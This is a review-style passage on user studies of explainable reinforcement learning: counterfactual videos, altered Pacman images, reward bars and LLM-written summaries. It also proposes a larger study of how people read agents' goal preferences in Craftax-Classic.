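*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which shows viewers what would have happened if an agent had chosen a different action. The program makes the agent take its second-best action once, lets it act normally for seven steps, and shows the result next to what the agent actually did. For example, if a driving agent passes up a clear fast lane to stay on the right, a viewer might infer that it prioritizes the right-hand lane over speed.

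The researchers used Highway again, with three agents and four scenes for each. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three types, one per agent. The table shows how often they correctly judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more, and how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 |
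|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested | 5.40 |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

Combining the two explanations clearly helped. The bars show what the agent expects, and the videos show what its choice leads to. How well people did with only one explanation is less clear. The paper describes a choice between two rewards, where guessing would be right half the time, but also calls the results for each single explanation better than random. That would make sense if participants could also answer "indifferent", as in the 2022 study.

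Participants didn't like the combination that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and 28 ranked the alternative outcomes first, although these led to the fewest correct answers. In the first study, the people who saw only scenes were the most satisfied and the least accurate, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant.

COViz's two videos can also look nearly the same, because an agent can often undo a single forced action straight away. To help avoid this, Amitai and colleagues chose scenes in which the alternative led to a very different value estimate.

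### Changing the scene instead of the action

Another approach is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to make small changes to a Pacman screen that would lead the agent to choose another action. If Pacman takes a detour but would go straight in an altered image with a ghost removed, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

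Participants saw five scenes for each of three agents and chose up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They earned a point for each agent they got right. Their average scores out of 3 were:

- 0.80 for the 30 participants who saw no altered images;
- 1.18 for the 28 who saw images from an older method;
- 1.65 for the 23 who saw images from the new method.

The improvement from 0.80 to 1.65 is large, but some of it may come from the researchers removing people who never looked at the altered images. Nobody in the group without images could be removed for this reason. The remaining 23 may therefore have been more diligent than average.

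The altered images also often failed to produce the intended action. When the researchers fed them back to the Pacman agents, the new method's images succeeded only 46% to 59% of the time, and the older method's 20% to 28%. People still learned something about the agents, perhaps from which objects the generator tended to change.

The better understanding didn't help participants choose between agents. The three groups did about equally well when asked which of two agents they would pick to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues explain that choosing well also takes knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

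Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) compared that image generator with *RACCER*, a method that searches the agent's possible futures for a situation that the agent could reach in a few likely steps and in which it would reliably choose the other action. In the game they used, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid, with trees and walls in the way. After seeing explanations, participants predicted the agent's actions in ten new situations. The 63 people who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the 58 who saw the image generator's. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

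Participants then chose between two agents, one that avoided actions that carried a penalty and one that finished as quickly as possible. The RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time and the other group 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### Predicting, ranking and choosing

These results make more sense if predicting an action, naming a preference and choosing an agent are separate abilities. In the dragon game, the two agents differed most clearly when they met a wall, which one went around and the other chopped down. Any competent agent shoots when the dragon is in line, so a person could predict many of the agents' actions without noticing how they differed.

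Someone may know that an agent gives ghosts the highest priority and still be unable to predict whether it will turn left, because that depends on the maze and on what the agent has learned about it. Choosing an agent also requires judging which priorities suit the job.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports a similar split among four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's. A statistical analysis separated the measures into two components: agreement about which features matter and how much, and agreement about how to behave. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, so researchers who want to know whether people can read an agent's priorities should ask about priorities and not only about the next action.

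### Satisfaction is not understanding

Researchers still measure satisfaction, which is easier than testing any of these abilities. In the evaluation for *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The explanations helped you understand what the agents were doing." Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings show what people think of an explanation but not whether it works. They still see a use for ratings alongside objective tests.

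People can prefer written summaries of an agent's behaviour without being better at identifying the agent from them. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave a language model descriptions of 50 episodes of an agent's play and had it summarise the agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these summaries to selected video clips. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, they did not do significantly better with the text than with the clips.

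Some participants said the text explained why the agent acted as it did. The language model had only a record of the behaviour, so any reasons it gave were guesses. It reported that an agent "prioritizes opening the red door before the blue door". According to the same summary, this order follows the task's constraints, so it is no better evidence of a preference than collecting wood before stone in Crafter.

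Satisfaction can mislead outside reinforcement learning too. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people reported being satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but offer nothing useful. Their satisfaction was only weakly related to how well they did on a test.

### From four rewards to hundreds of tasks

All these studies used small games, and those that tested preferences involved only a few rewards or goals. Their negative results probably carry over to larger agents. If people can't identify one of four goals from a saliency map of Pacman, they are unlikely to do better with hundreds of possible goals. The positive results are much less certain to carry over. People can easily compare three bars but not 256, and a handful of scenes can't show what an agent prefers in most of the 32,640 possible pairs of 256 goals.

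More direct evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared ways of explaining rewards that had different numbers of features. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Telling them the reward directly worked at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information took more effort. Grouping related features worked next best and reduced the effort in complex cases.

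Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied what such grouping costs. They used a score for how well a person reads a ranking:

$$FR = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of true statements of the form "A matters more than B", and $H$ is the set of such statements in the person's ranking. Suppose an agent ranks diamonds above pickaxes and pickaxes above wood, and a person swaps the last two. The person gets two of the three pairs right, so the sets share two statements out of four distinct statements in total, and the score is 0.5. A random ranking gets about half the pairs right and scores roughly a third.

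In one experiment, 45 participants saw a grid of squares with different values, simplified into one to eight regions. The more the regions obscured the true values, the worse people ranked the features, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 in two versions of the grid. More detail was associated with greater effort, but the association was statistically significant in only one version. Grouping therefore helps only if the groups match the agent's values. In Crafter, a group called "survival" would hide the difference between an agent that cares about water and one that cares about food.

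### A test with many goals

A study of the larger case could use Craftax-Classic, with agents trained on 4, 22 or 136 goals, so that the number of goals changes but the game doesn't:

1. The researchers would train agents with known, different rewards, using several random seeds for each.
2. They would record each agent's choices between pairs of goals, with controls for ability and distance. These choices would be the answer key. They would leave out pairs that the technology tree decides, and specify the situation wherever a preference depends on it.
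3. They would show each participant one of five explanations: ordinary video, reward bars, reward bars with alternative outcomes, a ranked list of goals in groups, or the same list in a shuffled order.
4. They would ask participants to predict actions, name the preferred goal in a pair, and choose an agent for a job, and to rate their confidence each time.

With the shuffled list, the researchers could measure readability separately from faithfulness by scoring each answer about a pair twice, once against the list and once against the agent's choices. Someone who read the shuffled list perfectly would score 100% on the first measure and about 50% on the second. If people were equally confident with both lists, their confidence would not help them spot a false ranking.

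The participants should include people who build and debug agents. Nearly all the participants in the studies above were members of the public recruited online, and specialists might read a chart of expected rewards much better.

The study would have to be larger than the existing ones. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% on questions about pairs takes about 390 independent answers per group. Answers from the same person are correlated, so if each participant answered 20 questions and that correlation were 0.1, each group would need about 56 people. Testing five explanations, each with three different numbers of goals, would take 15 groups, or about 840 people. At the £5 that Towers and colleagues paid each participant, this would cost about £4,200, so the harder part would probably be training the agents and establishing what each one prefers.
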